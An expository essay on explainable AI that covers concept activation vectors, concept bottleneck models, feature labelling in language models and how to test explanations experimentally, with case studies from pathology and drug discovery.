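Concept activation vectors let a person ask directly whether a network's output depends on a chosen concept. Kim, Wattenberg and colleagues (2017), in *Interpretability Beyond Feature Attribution*, introduced them with the question of whether a classifier uses stripes to recognise zebras. The procedure has six steps:

1. The user collects pictures of striped things and a set of random pictures. In one of their tests, 30 pictures per concept were enough.
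2. The network processes both sets, and the user records its activations at one layer.
3. A simple classifier finds the flat boundary that best separates the two sets of activations. The concept activation vector v is the direction at right angles to this boundary, pointing towards the striped examples.
4. For each zebra picture x, the user calculates how the network's zebra score would change if the activations moved slightly in that direction:

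   S(x) = ∇h(f(x)) · v

Here f(x) is the activations, h is the zebra score that the network computes from them, and ∇h is the derivatives of that score. The concept's final score is the share of zebra pictures for which S(x) is positive. The user repeats the procedure with different random pictures, typically 500 times, and discards the concept if its scores do not differ reliably from 0.5.

Suppose there are only two activations, v = (0.6, 0.8), and the derivatives for one zebra picture are (2, −1). Then S = 0.6 × 2 − 0.8 × 1 = 0.4, so moving towards "striped" raises the zebra score for this picture. If S is positive for 80 of 100 zebra pictures, the final score is 0.8.

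Kim and colleagues checked the method on networks trained with pictures that had captions written across them. They measured how much each network depended on the captions by removing them and recording the drop in accuracy. The concept scores closely followed these results. Fifty people looked at heat maps for some of the same networks and judged whether the picture or the caption mattered more to the network. They were right 52% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and were about as confident when wrong as when right.

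In a medical test, the concepts were signs doctors use to grade diabetic eye disease. For mild cases, a model gave a high score to a type of aneurysm that doctors associate with the next grade up. The model also often graded mild cases as moderate. The score came from the model, but domain knowledge supplied the list of signs and showed that the aneurysm belonged to the wrong grade.

The user chooses the concepts, so one that nobody thinks of gets no score. It can also distort the scores of other concepts, because a concept's score absorbs the contribution of any concepts correlated with it, according to *ICON decomposition* (2026). The same paper reports that scores can shift substantially after small changes to the example pictures. *ConceptBasis* (2026) gives the example of an "airplane" direction that also captures sky, which could make a network that responds only to sky appear to use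 airplanes. *Probing the Probes* (2025) found that concept vectors often classify examples accurately while relying heavily on such spurious correlations, so an accurate boundary in step 3 does not rule out this problem.

*ConceptBasis* estimates all the labelled concepts together, so that "airplane" gets credit only for what "sky" doesn't already cover. This works if "sky" is one of the labelled concepts.

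CRAFT first extracts patterns from the network and then leaves people to name them, so it can reveal patterns nobody expected. In a separate test, participants without expertise in the field picked the odd image crop out of five 61% of the time, so the groups do look coherent to people. But people may agree that certain crops belong together and still be wrong about why the network groups them.

### Building the concepts into a model

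A concept bottleneck model has its vocabulary from the start. Koh, Nguyen and colleagues (2020), in *Concept Bottleneck Models*, split the computation in two. One part, g, predicts a list of concepts from the image, and the other, f, predicts the outcome from those concepts alone:

ŷ = f(g(x))

For knee x-rays, the bottleneck models used ten concepts that radiologists already use to grade arthritis, such as bone spurs and a narrowed joint space. The best versions had an average error of 0.418 on a grading scale from 0 to 3, slightly better than the 0.441 of an ordinary network. For photographs of 200 bird species, the models used 112 attributes such as wing colour. The best version misclassified 19.9% of the birds, compared with 17.5% for an ordinary network.

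A radiologist who disagrees with a predicted concept can replace it and see how the grade changes. Correcting two concepts per x-ray reduced the error from above 0.4 to about 0.3. Koh and colleagues stress that such a correction changes a number inside the model, not the patient's knee.

The designers and their experts choose the concepts before training, and their list is rarely complete. *In Defense of Information Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) considers a model that has to recognise reptiles when "scales" is not on the list. If the model uses only the listed concepts, it loses accuracy. To avoid that loss, it has to encode information about scales in its representations of the other concepts.

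Many concept bottleneck models can leak information because they pass on decimals instead of a plain yes or no. Suppose a model gives "four legs" a value of 0.91 for animals with scales and 0.97 for animals without. Both values mean "yes" to a reader, but the second part of the model can use the difference to detect scales. *Towards Reasonable Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) defines leakage as the accuracy a model achieves above the maximum possible from the true concepts alone. If the true concepts allow 80% and the model reaches 88%, the leakage is 8 percentage points.

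When Koh and colleagues trained one x-ray model with little weight on getting the concepts right, replacing its predicted concepts with the true ones made its grades slightly worse, so its "bone spurs" value evidently carried something other than bone spurs. *Do Concept Bottleneck Models Learn as Intended?* (2021) reports that learned concepts did not correspond to anything meaningful in the input, though it relied on post-hoc interpretability methods, which have their own weaknesses.

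Researchers disagree about whether to prevent leakage. *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models* (2025) treats it as a defect because it makes models harder to interpret and correct. *In Defense of Information Leakage* argues that models with incomplete concept lists cannot be useful without it. *Foundations of Interpretable Models* (2025) argues that extra information about the outcome can be useful if designers control it well, but that it is always undesirable for one concept to carry information about another.

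Readers of an explanation need to be able to tell when something unlisted affects the model's output. Quasi-explanations use terms foreign to the domain, whereas a leaking bottleneck uses familiar terms that no longer have their usual meaning. *Harmful Partial Interventions and Benign Leakage in Concept-based Models* (2026) studies an alternative that adds unnamed values alongside the named concepts, so users can at least see that the list is incomplete. But Koh and colleagues warn that such a side channel prevents users from cleanly correcting a single concept, because the unnamed values may also encode it.

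Language models can now write the list of concepts. *Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) describes a method in which a language model proposes concepts and CLIP, a model that scores how well a text fits an image, labels the images instead of human annotators. This saves a great deal of work, but CLIP's labels may not reflect what a particular image contains. *In Defense of Information Leakage* adds that concept bottleneck models still tend to be less accurate than ordinary networks, and that they assume someone can put the relevant concepts into words.

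### Looking concepts up

An ontology is a formal description of the kinds of things in a domain and how they are related. A medical ontology might include the facts that insulin is a drug that lowers blood glucose and that type 1 diabetes is a form of diabetes. Confalonieri and Guizzardi's *On the Multiple Roles of Ontologies in Explainable AI* describes three uses for ontologies: giving developers a shared vocabulary for explanations, enriching an explanation with related facts, and adjusting its level of detail. For the hospital model, a program could match the highlighted feature "insulin" to its entry in the ontology, follow the links to related concepts, and mention "diabetes medication" to a patient but a particular type of insulin to a specialist.

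The people who built the ontology choose its concepts, so it may link insulin to a true fact that has nothing to do with why the model gives insulin a high score. An ontology of religion would have no entry for "Posting", the header word that Ribeiro and colleagues' classifier relied on. A program that had to return an entry would pick the nearest one, which would make a quirk of the data look like a religious reason.

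Weber, Shrestha and Johs (2021), in *Knowledge-based XAI through CBR*, wrote explanations separately from the model. CBR stands for case-based reasoning, which solves new problems by comparing them with old ones. For a network that accepted or rejected 54 invented loan applications, they wrote 15 explanations using their own knowledge of credit and online sources. One explanation was that applicants with no job are rejected unless their credit score is excellent. A second program then learned to pick an explanation for each decision. It agreed with the team's choice 54% of the time, and 66% after they added features based on domain knowledge.

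They carried out a similar study on a network that recognised dogs. The program picked the right explanation 32.5% of the time when given a measure of how closely each picture resembled a typical frog, compared with 24.2% without it. The network's pictures had shown only dogs, cats, horses and trucks. Resemblance to a frog may help a program sort explanations, but that is hardly evidence that the network used it. The accuracy figures measure agreement with explanations that the team had assigned in advance, so they would be just as high if the network had reached the same outputs in some other way.

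### Prose written by language models

A language model can translate highlighted inputs into domain concepts in one step. In *Tell Me a Story!*, Martens, Hinns and colleagues (2023) gave language models SHAP scores and asked for a short narrative explaining the prediction. Over 90% of the members of the public they surveyed found the narratives convincing.

For the hospital patient, a language model would receive scores of 2.5 for insulin and 1.5 for the diagnosis. It might write that the patient's use of insulin suggests advanced diabetes, which often leads to complications and further hospital stays. The order of importance comes from the scores, but the claims about advanced diabetes and complications come from medical writing in the model's training data.

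Anyone can check the first part against the scores, and a program could do so automatically by extracting which features the narrative mentions, in what order, and whether each raises or lowers the risk. The second part is harder to check because the scores contain no reasons to compare it with. If the hospital model had learned to use insulin only because one ward recorded it unusually carefully, the scores and the narrative could both be identical. The survey result therefore shows that the narratives are plausible, but a fluent writer with wide medical knowledge can produce a plausible narrative without knowing anything about the model.

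This suggests testing any added knowledge by replacing the model with one that works differently and checking whether the added words change. Kim and colleagues' concept scores changed when a network relied on captions instead of pictures. The medical reasons in a generated narrative would change only if the scores or the prompt did. These reasons don't describe the model, though they may be medically sound, and a doctor may find them useful as a hypothesis about patients.

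### Labels for features inside a language model

Researchers have applied something close to this test to automatically written labels. Here a "feature" is something inside a network rather than an input. It is usually a direction in the network's activations that seems to respond to one kind of thing. A large language model can have millions of these features, far too many for people to label by hand. So a second language model reads the text excerpts in which a feature is most active and writes a label such as "names of plants". To score the label, a language model uses it to predict where the feature will be active in new text.

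*Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two meanings of "feature": the internal component itself, which philosophers call the vehicle, and what it represents, its content. A feature's label is a claim about its content, so whether the label is true depends on what determines that content. Williams and colleagues ask whether it is the inputs that activate the component or the component's effects on what the model does.

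Gur-Arieh, Mayan and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Automated Interpretability with Output-Centric Feature Descriptions*, found that labels based on the text that activates a feature often fail to capture the feature's effect on the output. Labels captured this effect better when they were based on the words that amplifying the feature makes more likely. Combining the two kinds of evidence gave the best results.

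In *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) extracted features from language models with random weights, which had learned nothing from text. An automatic labelling program gave these features scores similar to those of features from trained models. The labels can still be correct, because a random network can respond to some words more than others. But a high score does not show that the model has learned the concept or uses it to produce its output. Showing that requires changing the feature and observing the effect.

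Williams and colleagues also doubt that a network has a single correct set of features to label. One broad feature may split into several narrow ones, depending on the settings of the extraction method. They argue that researchers should judge each way of dividing features by how well it supports prediction and intervention for a particular purpose. On this view, domain knowledge can help researchers choose a useful division, but they determine whether a label is true of the model by experimenting on it.

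### Concepts that have no name yet

All of these methods work best when a model's concepts resemble ones that people already have. This is likely for knee x-rays, where radiologists define the grades by the same signs that the model uses, but unlikely for a model that outperforms people at its task, because its advantage may come from concepts that no expert could list.

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap*, Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023) looked for such concepts in AlphaZero, a Google DeepMind program that learned chess by playing against itself. They started from positions in which AlphaZero prefers one line of play to another and searched for a direction in its activations that separates the two. Two filters then removed most of the candidates. A concept had to be teachable, meaning that a weaker version of AlphaZero played more like the stronger one after training on examples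 of it. It also had to be new, meaning that activations from AlphaZero's own games captured it better than activations from human games did.

Four of the world's best grandmasters then tried to solve chess positions that illustrated the surviving concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and attempted new positions illustrating the same concepts. All four did better on the new positions than on the first set. With only four players, this is preliminary evidence, and practice may account for part of the improvement.

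Still, the study avoids a weakness of matching. Nobody had to guess the concepts in advance, and the first check on each one was whether it changed how another program played, not whether it sounded sensible. The grandmasters learned from examples without needing names for the concepts, but they did need to know a great deal about chess. A beginner shown the same moves would probably have learned only that AlphaZero preferred them, which explains little more than a highlighted input does.

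## From a highlighted feature to a tested claim about the world

The grandmasters could check what they had learned from AlphaZero by solving new positions, but a doctor who concludes from a high score for insulin that insulin marks advanced diabetes has no similar way to test that conclusion.

According to Boge and Mosig, the hypothesis this doctor has formed from a score and domain knowledge still needs testing. It must make predictions that could fail, and researchers must check those predictions against evidence other than the data they used to build and test the model.

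### Why a good story is not enough

An untested reading of a heat map resembles a just-so story. Stephen Jay Gould and Richard Lewontin complained in 1979 that biologists could always invent some use for an animal's trait, so no observation could prove their approach wrong. Biologists have successfully tested some evolutionary explanations, so Boge and Mosig do not conclude that such explanations are unscientific. They conclude that each one must be tested against data separately and be precise enough for researchers to say which results would make them reject it.

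Their main historical example is scurvy. In the eighteenth century the naval surgeon James Lind showed that lemons cured it, and in 1797 the British navy introduced a daily ration. The remedy then kept failing for more than a century, and nobody knew why. Boiling the juice or storing it in copper made it much less effective, as did replacing Mediterranean lemons with West Indian limes. The discovery of vitamin C explained these failures and led to a cheap synthetic treatment. Until then, "lemons" was a little like a highlighted feature, because it identified what worked without explaining why.

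People can sometimes manage without the explanation. In *Causality and scientific explanation of artificial intelligence systems in biomedicine*, Boge and Mosig (2024) contrast vitamin C with lithium. Clinical trials support lithium as a treatment for bipolar disorder, although nobody knows how it works. They expect that some AI systems will also perform well for years without an explanation, and that the need for one will become obvious when a system fails unexpectedly.

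### A hypothesis about the sample

The account builds on a procedure from medical imaging that Schuhmacher, Schörner and colleagues (2022) set out in *A framework for falsifiable explanations of machine learning models*. It goes as follows:

1. Researchers take a physical sample, such as a slice of tissue, and run an experiment on it. This yields data x, such as an image.
2. The model turns the data into two outputs, f(x) = (y, h). Here y is a label, such as "cancerous", and h is something a person can interpret, such as a heat map.
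3. The researchers state a hypothesis that connects h with the sample, for instance that the bright areas of the map are where the tissue contains tumour. This hypothesis is the explanation.
4. From the hypothesis they derive a prediction about a different experiment on the same sample.
5. They run that experiment, and the result supports the hypothesis or counts against it.

The hypothesis has to be about the sample because an image contains only what the original experiment recorded. A laboratory can go back to the tissue and stain it, or cut out part and sequence its DNA. Schuhmacher and colleagues criticise earlier frameworks, including the one by Roscher and colleagues, for checking explanations only against data.

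They also want experiments, rather than an expert's impression of a heat map, to decide whether an explanation is good. Experts are still necessary, because somebody has to know how tumours develop to state the hypothesis and what a stained tumour looks like to design the test.

The definition does not require the model to use h when it computes y. A classifier might recognise cancer from a hospital's mark in the corner of the image, while a separate program attached to it draws excellent maps of tumours. The hypothesis that the maps show tumour would pass every test but explain nothing about the classifier's labels. Schuhmacher and colleagues recognise a stricter version that rules this out, in which the model first computes h and then derives y from h alone. They call explanations of this kind much stronger.

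### Measuring explanatory power

A test rarely settles a matter outright, so Boge and Mosig avoid Karl Popper's rule that a reproducible counterexample refutes a theory. They use a measure of explanatory power that the philosophers Jonah Schupbach and Jan Sprenger defended in 2011. For a hypothesis H and a piece of new evidence E, it is

power = [ P(H | E) − P(H | not E) ] / [ P(H | E) + P(H | not E) ].

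P(H | E) is the probability of hypothesis H if evidence E turns up, and P(H | not E) is its probability if E does not. Both probabilities also depend on earlier evidence. The measure is 1 if H explains E perfectly, 0 if H is irrelevant to E, and −1 if H would perfectly explain the absence of E.

Let H be the hypothesis that insulin only marks advanced disease, and suppose that the sole alternative is that insulin itself causes readmission. Each has a probability of 0.5. Researchers compare patients on insulin with equally ill patients on other treatments, and E is the result that both groups return to hospital about equally often. Because small groups vary by chance, E has a probability of 0.9 if H is true and 0.3 if H is false. Then:

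- P(E) = 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.6
- P(H | E) = 0.45 / 0.6 = 0.75
- P(H | not E) = 0.05 / 0.4 = 0.125
- power = (0.75 − 0.125) / (0.75 + 0.125) ≈ 0.71

With the same starting probability of 0.5, other tests would give other values:

| Probability of E if H is true | Probability of E if H is false | Explanatory power |
|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 0.01 | 0.98 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.71 |
| 0.9 | 0.9 | 0 |
| 0.3 | 0.9 | −0.56 |

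If E is just as likely when H is false, H has no power to explain it, however well the two fit together. In the ideal test, E is nearly certain under one hypothesis and nearly impossible under its rival. The insulin comparison falls short of that because it favours H but leaves the rival with a probability of 0.25.

High explanatory power does not make a hypothesis probable. If H had started with a probability of 0.1, its power would be higher, at 0.88, because E would have been more surprising if we had not assumed H. Yet the probability of H after the test would be only 0.25.

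The measure also does not test whether H is the right kind of thing to explain E. In the flagpole puzzle, a hypothesis about the shadow would score close to 1 as an explanation of the pole's height. Rejecting that explanation requires domain knowledge. So does setting the probabilities, because 0.9 and 0.3 depend on how much readmission rates normally vary.

### Tumours under a stain

Schuhmacher and colleagues tested their framework on bowel tissue, using 100 samples from patients with colorectal cancer and 100 cancer-free samples. They imaged the tissue with an infrared microscope, which measures 427 wavelengths at every point without chemically altering the sample. The network was trained on small image patches labelled only as cancerous or cancer-free, with no indication of where the tumour was. It first produces an activation map and then computes the label from the average activation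 across the tissue, which meets the stricter version of the definition.

Domain knowledge shaped the map before anyone interpreted it. A pathologist had chosen cancer patches with at least 20% tumour-related tissue, and training rewarded maps that marked between 5% and 95% of the tissue in them. Without the upper limit, the network could have marked all the tissue in every cancerous patch.

The hypothesis was that activation marks tumour and the tissue associated with it. To test this, the team stained the same slices with pathologists' usual dyes, and a pathologist outlined the tumour-associated regions. The team measured how well the activation matched these outlines with the Dice score, which is twice the area of overlap divided by the sum of the two areas and is 1 for a perfect match. The average score across 25 slides was 0.63, with a standard deviation of 0.18.

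The activated areas consistently lay inside the outlined ones. If a map lies entirely inside the outline, a score of 0.63 means that it covers about 46% of the outlined region. Schuhmacher and colleagues call the agreement good and attribute the shortfall at least partly to poor image quality, which made the outlines less accurate. That may be right, but it is hard to say how low a score would have refuted the hypothesis. The pathologist also included immune cells and connective tissue that need not contain any tumour cells, so the overlap doesn't show which of these tissues the network responds to.

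The heat maps added to knowledge of the network, not of cancer, because the test relied on pathologists' existing ability to recognise a tumour. Boge and Mosig mention the rival hypothesis that such a network responds to something like bright pixels instead of cancerous tissue. An independent stain can help decide between the two hypotheses. Boge and Mosig accept that the explanation in this case is about the model. It still needs domain knowledge, because people have to know what a tumour is to state or test the claim that the network finds tumours.

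In a separate experiment, the team trained the same kind of network on images of tissue that was already stained, and compared its maps with those of an attribution method applied to an ordinary network. Measured against a pathologist's reading of the same ten large images, the average Dice scores were 0.66 for the team's network and 0.55 for the attribution method. Schuhmacher and colleagues point out that staining could not serve as a second experiment here, because the network had already seen the stain. Relying on a pathologist's reading of the same images is closer to the usual practice that they criticise.

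### Heat maps that agree with the textbook

Some tumours have microsatellite instability, in which a faulty repair system lets errors build up in short, repetitive stretches of DNA. Some of these errors alter proteins, and immune cells react to the altered proteins and enter the tumour in a distinctive pattern. Doctors test for this instability because it helps predict whether immunotherapy will work.

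Networks can now detect microsatellite instability from stained slides accurately enough for clinical use. Boge and Mosig discuss a 2023 study by Wagner and colleagues whose network produces eight heat maps for each slide. One map showed that the network used mucus-rich regions, which pathologists already associate with the instability. The other patterns also matched what pathologists expected from the known mechanism.

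The maps seem to explain the disease mainly because readers already know the mechanism. Boge and Mosig write that "almost all the work is done by the background knowledge here". Someone who had never heard of the mechanism would see only patches of mucus. Experts used the mechanism to interpret the maps, so they cannot also count the maps' agreement with it as a test. Pathologists already knew that mucus is associated with instability, so they would expect an accurate network to use it whether or not their account of the mechanism is correct. The evidence is equally likely either way, so the explanatory power is close to 0.

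Boge and Mosig's 2024 paper examines another study of the same problem, by Niehues and colleagues. Heat maps for unstable tumours tended to highlight poorly formed glands and connective tissue full of immune cells, which confirmed earlier observations. As a new test, a laboratory could stain the highlighted areas for particular immune cells, or cut them out with a laser and analyse their proteins. Boge and Mosig remark that, in the tumour studies they reviewed, researchers had not systematically run such tests.

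Such maps also may not show what a network relies on. *Explainable AI for computational pathology identifies model limitations and tissue biomarkers* describes a method that alters patches of tissue in a slide image and measures how the prediction changes. In models trained to detect the spread of breast cancer, the widely used attention maps often highlighted regions that did not directly influence the prediction. If the same is true of the microsatellite networks, a map could highlight the features described in textbooks even though the network used something else.

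So experts learned no new biology from the maps. At best, the maps showed that the network uses signs that pathologists recognise, which is useful to know before relying on it. The 2026 review *Machine learning and AI for cancer research and care* lists checking a model against clinical and biological knowledge as a common use of attribution methods in cancer studies. Researchers might have learned more about cancer from a map that didn't match the textbook, because they would have had to find out whether the network or the textbook was wrong.

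### Caffeine in dual-target compounds

The most promising of the three cases comes from drug research. Most drugs act by attaching to a particular protein, called a target, and some compounds act on two. In *Explainable machine learning predictions of dual-target compounds reveal characteristic structural features*, Feldmann, Philipps and Bajorath (2021) looked for structures that distinguish dual-target compounds from single-target ones. One of their target pairs was monoamine oxidase B, an enzyme that breaks down dopamine, and the adenosine A2A receptor. Both are involved in diseases such as Parkinson's.

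Their data contained 52 compounds known to act on both targets and 5,498 known to act on only one. They described each compound as a list of small groups of neighbouring atoms and trained a random forest to tell the two kinds apart. Its accuracy, averaged over the two classes, was 95%. It did no better than guessing on a different pair of targets, so what it had learned was specific to the first pair.

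To find out what that was, they took the five atom groups with the highest Shapley values in each correctly classified dual-target compound and kept the ten that occurred most often. When they marked these groups on drawings of the molecules, the groups overlapped and in many cases outlined caffeine. The Shapley values identified only the fragments, and recognizing caffeine in them required knowledge of chemistry.

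Caffeine appeared in 27 of the 52 dual-target compounds and in only 135 single-target ones. The model wrongly classified nearly all of those 135 as dual-target, which is good evidence that it treats caffeine as a sign of dual activity, but doesn't show that caffeine really has this effect. Only 27 of the 162 compounds with caffeine, or 17%, had a record of acting on both targets, though this is far above the 1% for all compounds. Feldmann and colleagues suspect that many of the 135 had never been tested on both targets. For 17 of the 135, they found reports of activity against the other target that was too weak to count.

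They then searched the literature and found that chemists had already made caffeine derivatives that act on both targets. Boge and Mosig regard this as independent confirmation, because the derivatives belonged to a different class of molecules from those in the data. They conclude that a link between caffeine and dual activity was the only reasonable explanation left. The published results predated the hypothesis but, unlike the mechanism in the microsatellite case, had played no part in forming it, so they were still a test it could have failed.

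However, the confirmation is weaker than it sounds. *Dual inhibition of monoamine oxidase B* (Pretorius et al., 2008) describes several kinds of caffeine derivative. Those with one particular side chain blocked both targets strongly, while others with the same caffeine core were relatively weak against the enzyme. So the core isn't enough for strong dual activity, and it isn't necessary either, since 25 of the 52 dual-target compounds don't contain it. Boge and Mosig themselves suggest a better test, either altering the caffeine part of a molecule to see whether the dual activity disappears or comparing diverse compounds with and without caffeine.

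The data may also partly reflect what chemists chose to test. Pretorius's team was looking for dual-acting drugs, and *Dual-target-directed drugs that block monoamine oxidase B and adenosine A2A receptors* (Petzer, Castagnoli and colleagues, 2009) reviewed efforts to develop them from caffeine. If chemists mostly modified caffeine and tested the results on both targets, caffeine would be common among known dual-target compounds even if other structures worked just as well. A model trained on such records would give caffeine high scores whether or not it worked better than those other structures.

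Specialists in these two targets therefore probably learned little, though a chemist from outside the field would have learned where to look. The method did, however, recover a published finding about caffeine from chemical structures and activity records alone. For the other pair of targets, it picked out coumarin, which chemists had also already used to make compounds with the relevant dual activity. These results are a reason to take similar hints seriously where no literature exists yet.

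The test is still easy to skip. *Computational prioritization of multi-target inhibitors* (2026) applies SHAP to compounds for another pair of targets and says it aims to identify substructures that influence the inhibition of both. But SHAP identifies substructures that influence the model's prediction, and showing that they also influence the inhibition requires further evidence.

### Evidence or transparency

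The philosopher Emily Sullivan argued in 2022 that link uncertainty, a lack of evidence connecting a model to the phenomenon, is what prevents the model from helping people understand the world, rather than its opacity. Her main example is Thomas Schelling's model of segregation, in which households move because of preferences about their neighbours and neighbourhoods become divided. To use the model to understand real segregation, scientists need evidence that real people move for that reason, but they don't need to know how the program works.

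Knoks and Raleigh (2022), in *XAI and philosophical work on explanation*, summarise the view as distinguishing how something could happen from how it actually happens, which takes evidence to show. Sullivan thinks that a network that detects skin cancer from photographs can improve our understanding of moles, but that a network that guesses people's sexual orientation from their faces can't improve our understanding of how orientation relates to appearance.

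Tim Räz and Claus Beisbart replied that this is true only of a weak kind of understanding. Scientists can become more familiar with a subject by using an opaque model's outputs, but to understand why something happens, they need to know which features the model picks up and how it combines them. AlphaFold2 supports their reply. About 170,000 known protein structures link it to real proteins, but it does not provide a mechanism for how proteins fold.

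As Knoks and Raleigh point out, the parts of Schelling's model had labels from the start, so everyone knows which claims about households need evidence. By contrast, nobody knows at first what the parts of a trained neural network represent, so researchers can't yet tell which claims to gather evidence for. An attribution can help by identifying such a claim. A chemist can't investigate a random forest as a whole, but can investigate the claim that the caffeine core matters.

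Boge and Mosig take a middle position, arguing that scientists need to know what a model has picked up but not how it works. They cite particle physicists who gave a network an extra quantity calculated from physical laws and found that its performance hardly improved. When the physicists removed the information about such quantities from the data, performance collapsed. The network had evidently been using that information already, though the experiments did not show how the network extracted or stored it.

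This seems right for world-directed explanations. If experiments confirmed that the caffeine core causes dual activity, the finding would hold even if the Shapley values had misdescribed the model. An unfaithful attribution can lead to a true hypothesis by luck, although scientists who rely on one will probably waste more time on false leads. Evidence about chemistry cannot, however, make up for an unfaithful attribution when the claim is about the model itself.

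### When the reason lies in society

The domain knowledge in these cases came from biology and chemistry. In *Beyond Model Interpretability*, Smart and Kasirzadeh (2024) argue that explaining some outputs requires knowledge of social structures (the institutions, rules, resources and habits that shape what people can do). They accept that a saliency map may be enough for a model that distinguishes cats from dogs.

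One example is a model that predicts patients' risk of returning to hospital and underestimates it for some racial groups. An attribution method might show that a patient's total healthcare costs in the past year were important to the prediction. But patients from a group that has long been unable to afford adequate care will have low costs even when they are ill. The model treats those low costs as a sign of good health, when they may be a sign of unmet need.

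Suppose the model's risk rating is last year's care costs in thousands of dollars. Two patients are equally ill, but one received $5,000 of care and the other, who could not afford more, received $2,000. Their ratings are 5 and 2, and an attribution method correctly assigns the whole difference to costs. The formula is enough to explain each rating, but explaining why equally ill patients get different ratings also requires knowing that care depends on ability to pay. Smart and Kasirzadeh's argument is therefore convincing for the pattern of errors, but less so for the claim that a single output has no explanation without social knowledge.

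Smart and Kasirzadeh borrow an example from the philosopher Alan Garfinkel that supports this reading. A teacher decides in advance to give one A, 24 Bs and 25 Cs, and Mary gets the A. They agree with Garfinkel that "she wrote an original and thoughtful final" does not explain her grade, because under this rule she had to write the best one. Her work helps explain why she, rather than a classmate, got the A, but the grading rule explains why only one student got an A. As with the choice of a reference patient, the explanation depends on the comparison the questioner has in mind.

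Social background knowledge can also mislead. Smart and Kasirzadeh discuss three explanations of why women earn less than men: biological differences, women's own choices, and institutions and norms that put women at a disadvantage. A model that predicts pay could give a high score to a person's sex whichever explanation is true. Readers are likely to interpret the score according to the explanation they already believe, so here too the interpretation needs to be tested.

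Boge and Mosig restrict their account to the experimental natural sciences. People may change their behaviour once they know that someone is predicting it, which can undermine a test. This is a problem for a model of loan applications, since applicants can adjust what they report. It seems a poor reason to exclude the healthcare case, because patients did not go without treatment last year in response to an algorithm. If the explanation is right, then among patients with the same costs, those from the group with less access to care will be sicker. Researchers can check this with blood tests and diagnoses, which measure illness without relying on spending.

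## What the person reading the explanation already knows

Most people who receive an explanation can't run an experiment to test it, as researchers can when they use blood samples to test a claim about unequal access to care. A doctor on a busy ward or a rejected loan applicant has only the explanation and what they already know.

*Machine Explanations and Human Understanding* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2022) argues that people need some intuitions about the task before an explanation computed from the model alone can help them find the right answer or notice the model's mistakes. Without those intuitions, people can still use the explanation to learn about the model.

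### Three things a reader might understand

Take a model that sorts patients into those who will return to hospital and those who won't. Chen and colleagues separate three things that a person might understand about it:

- The task decision boundary divides the inputs according to the true answer. For one patient, the true answer y is whether the patient really returns.
- The model decision boundary divides the inputs according to the model's output, ŷ.
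- Model error covers the inputs where the two disagree. For one patient, z is 1 if y and ŷ differ and 0 if they match.

Chen and colleagues reviewed 32 papers that tested explanations on people and know of no quantitative measure of understanding outside these three. Asking people to guess the model's output, as Colin and colleagues did with foxes and leaves, measures how well they understand the model. Counting the correct decisions people make with the model's help measures how well they understand the task.

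"Intuition" here means any belief, true or false, that a person holds and that bears on the task, such as the belief that older people are less likely to reoffend. It doesn't include general abilities, such as telling the colours of a heat map apart. The term is a little broader than domain knowledge. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Valerie Chen, Liao and colleagues also include experience with the task and plain pattern recognition.

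### Why the explanation alone is not enough

The first theorem covers people who don't see the model's output. An explanation can help them guess it, because the explanation and the output come from the same model.

The second theorem covers people who do see the output. The reasoning goes roughly as follows:

1. A program computes the explanation from the model and uses no information about the true answer.
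2. Anyone who had the whole model and the input could therefore work out the explanation, so it adds nothing about y to what the model and the input already contain.
3. By assumption, the output is the model's best estimate of y, and nothing else inside the model could improve it.
4. A person without intuitions has no other source of information about y, so they do best to copy the output.
5. With only two classes, anyone who knows ŷ and z can work out y. A reliable way to pick out the wrong outputs would therefore also be a way to correct them, which the third step rules out.

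It follows that such a person, working with the model, can't do better than the model does alone.

Chen and colleagues illustrate this with an alien who knows no human language and has to sort news articles by topic. If the explanation highlights "basketball", the alien learns that the model connects this string of symbols with the sports category. The alien still doesn't know what sport is, or whether the model was right about this article.

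The result does not apply in the same way to tasks where people already know the answers, such as recognising objects. In these tasks, a person can spot a mistake from the output alone. An explanation can then help them work out how far the fault extends, as LIME did for the classifier that relied on the header word "Posting".

The proof also assumes that people use whatever information they have rationally, so it gives an upper limit on what an explanation can achieve.

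The claim about errors seems slightly too strong. Suppose a hospital calls back everyone with a rating above 3, and doctors see only the decision and the Shapley values. The values imply a rating of 3.1 for one patient and 4 for another. If decisions close to the threshold are wrong more often, someone who knows no medicine can tell that the first decision is more likely to be wrong, and so which patient to ask a specialist about. They should still follow the decision as long as it is more likely right than wrong, so the conclusion about decisions holds.

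### Learning from many cases

In the main proof, a person's understanding doesn't change from one case to the next. Chen and colleagues let it change in an appendix. They conclude that a judge who sees many risk predictions learns how the model behaves but, without intuitions, can't learn more about reoffending than the model contains. However, the judge in this scenario sees only predictions and never finds out who reoffended.

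Feedback about outcomes makes a difference. Suppose a clerk with no medical knowledge follows 100 patients whom a model expects to return to hospital, and notes which feature had the highest score for each:

| Highest-scoring feature | Returned | Did not return |
|---|---|---|
| Insulin | 64 | 16 |
| Ward code | 8 | 12 |

The clerk would have been right 72 times by trusting every prediction, and 64 + 12 = 76 times by rejecting those that relied mainly on the ward code. If future patients are similar, the clerk can now do better than the model, but only with the feature scores.

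So the result may not hold when the clerk gets feedback over many cases, but only because the feedback changes what the proof assumes. The clerk now has some knowledge of the task, which came from the patients' outcomes rather than the explanations. The model's outputs also weren't the best available, since a developer with the same 100 outcomes could have corrected the model.

Still, the example suggests that a reader sometimes needs only a little background knowledge. The clerk has a tally of past results but doesn't know why the ward code misleads the model. Chen and colleagues recommend including tallies like this in the explanation, for instance by telling people that the model is right 90% of the time when a certain word is important.

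In many settings, people get no feedback on whether a decision was right. For example, a lender that turns someone down does not find out whether that person would have repaid the loan.

### Intuitions that help and intuitions that hurt

According to Chen and colleagues, a reader can use existing knowledge to judge whether the information a model used bears on the question (relevance) and whether it should push the answer in the direction it did (mechanism). For example, if a model predicts that someone will reoffend because they are well educated, a reader who believes that education makes reoffending less likely has a reason to doubt the prediction.

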